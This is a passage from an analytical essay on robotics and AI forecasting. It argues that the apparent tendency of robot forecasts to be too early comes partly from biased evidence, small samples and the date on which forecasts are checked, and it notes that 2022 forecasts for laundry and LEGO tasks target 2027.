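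However, much of the remaining evidence is biased. Brooks collected the executives' promises to show how strong the hype had been, and people remember a million missing robotaxis better than Waymo's two extra cities. Executives' forecasts about AI software were also too early in most of the cases that AI Forecast Ledger had settled. The difference between executives' promises about cars and panels' forecasts about mathematics is therefore partly due to the executives, unlike the panels, having something to sell.

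Without the companies' own promises and sales forecasts, the surveys leave only four physical tasks to mark. Laundry, LEGO and furniture were too early, and running was too late. If early and late errors were equally likely, the chance of at least three early ones in four would be

$$\frac{4 + 1}{2^4} = \frac{5}{16} \approx 31\%$$

which is no evidence of a general bias. The four aren't independent either. Laundry, LEGO and furniture all need good hands, so they may really be one error that appears three times.

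The date on which forecasts are checked also distorts the record. Suppose one person forecasts an invention for 2020 and another for 2040, and it will arrive in 2030. In 2026 only the 2020 forecast has been proved wrong, so the record contains one forecast that was too early and none that was too late. In a field where machines haven't yet done most of the tasks, nearly all the visible errors will be forecasts that were too early. AI has already done many of the mental tasks on the lists, so forecasts that were too late are easy to find. Part of the asymmetry would therefore appear even if forecasters were equally good at both subjects.

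The methods have changed too, with robots increasingly learning from large datasets, simulation and trial and error, much as the AI systems that surprised forecasters did. If forecasters still judge robots by the slow progress of the 2010s, their next predictions could be too late rather than too early. The 2022 date for running already looks like the errors about mathematics, though it is a less clear example because Lightning also owes a lot to its motors, legs and cooling.

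Learning in simulation has so far helped robots move on legs much more than it has helped them use their hands. Running did not take longer than expected, so robot forecasts are not always too early. For jobs that depend on touch, past forecasts still give some reason to expect delays, but not enough to estimate how long they will be. The forecasts made in 2022 for laundry and LEGO both give 2027 as the date, so two more forecasts for tasks that need hands can soon be checked.
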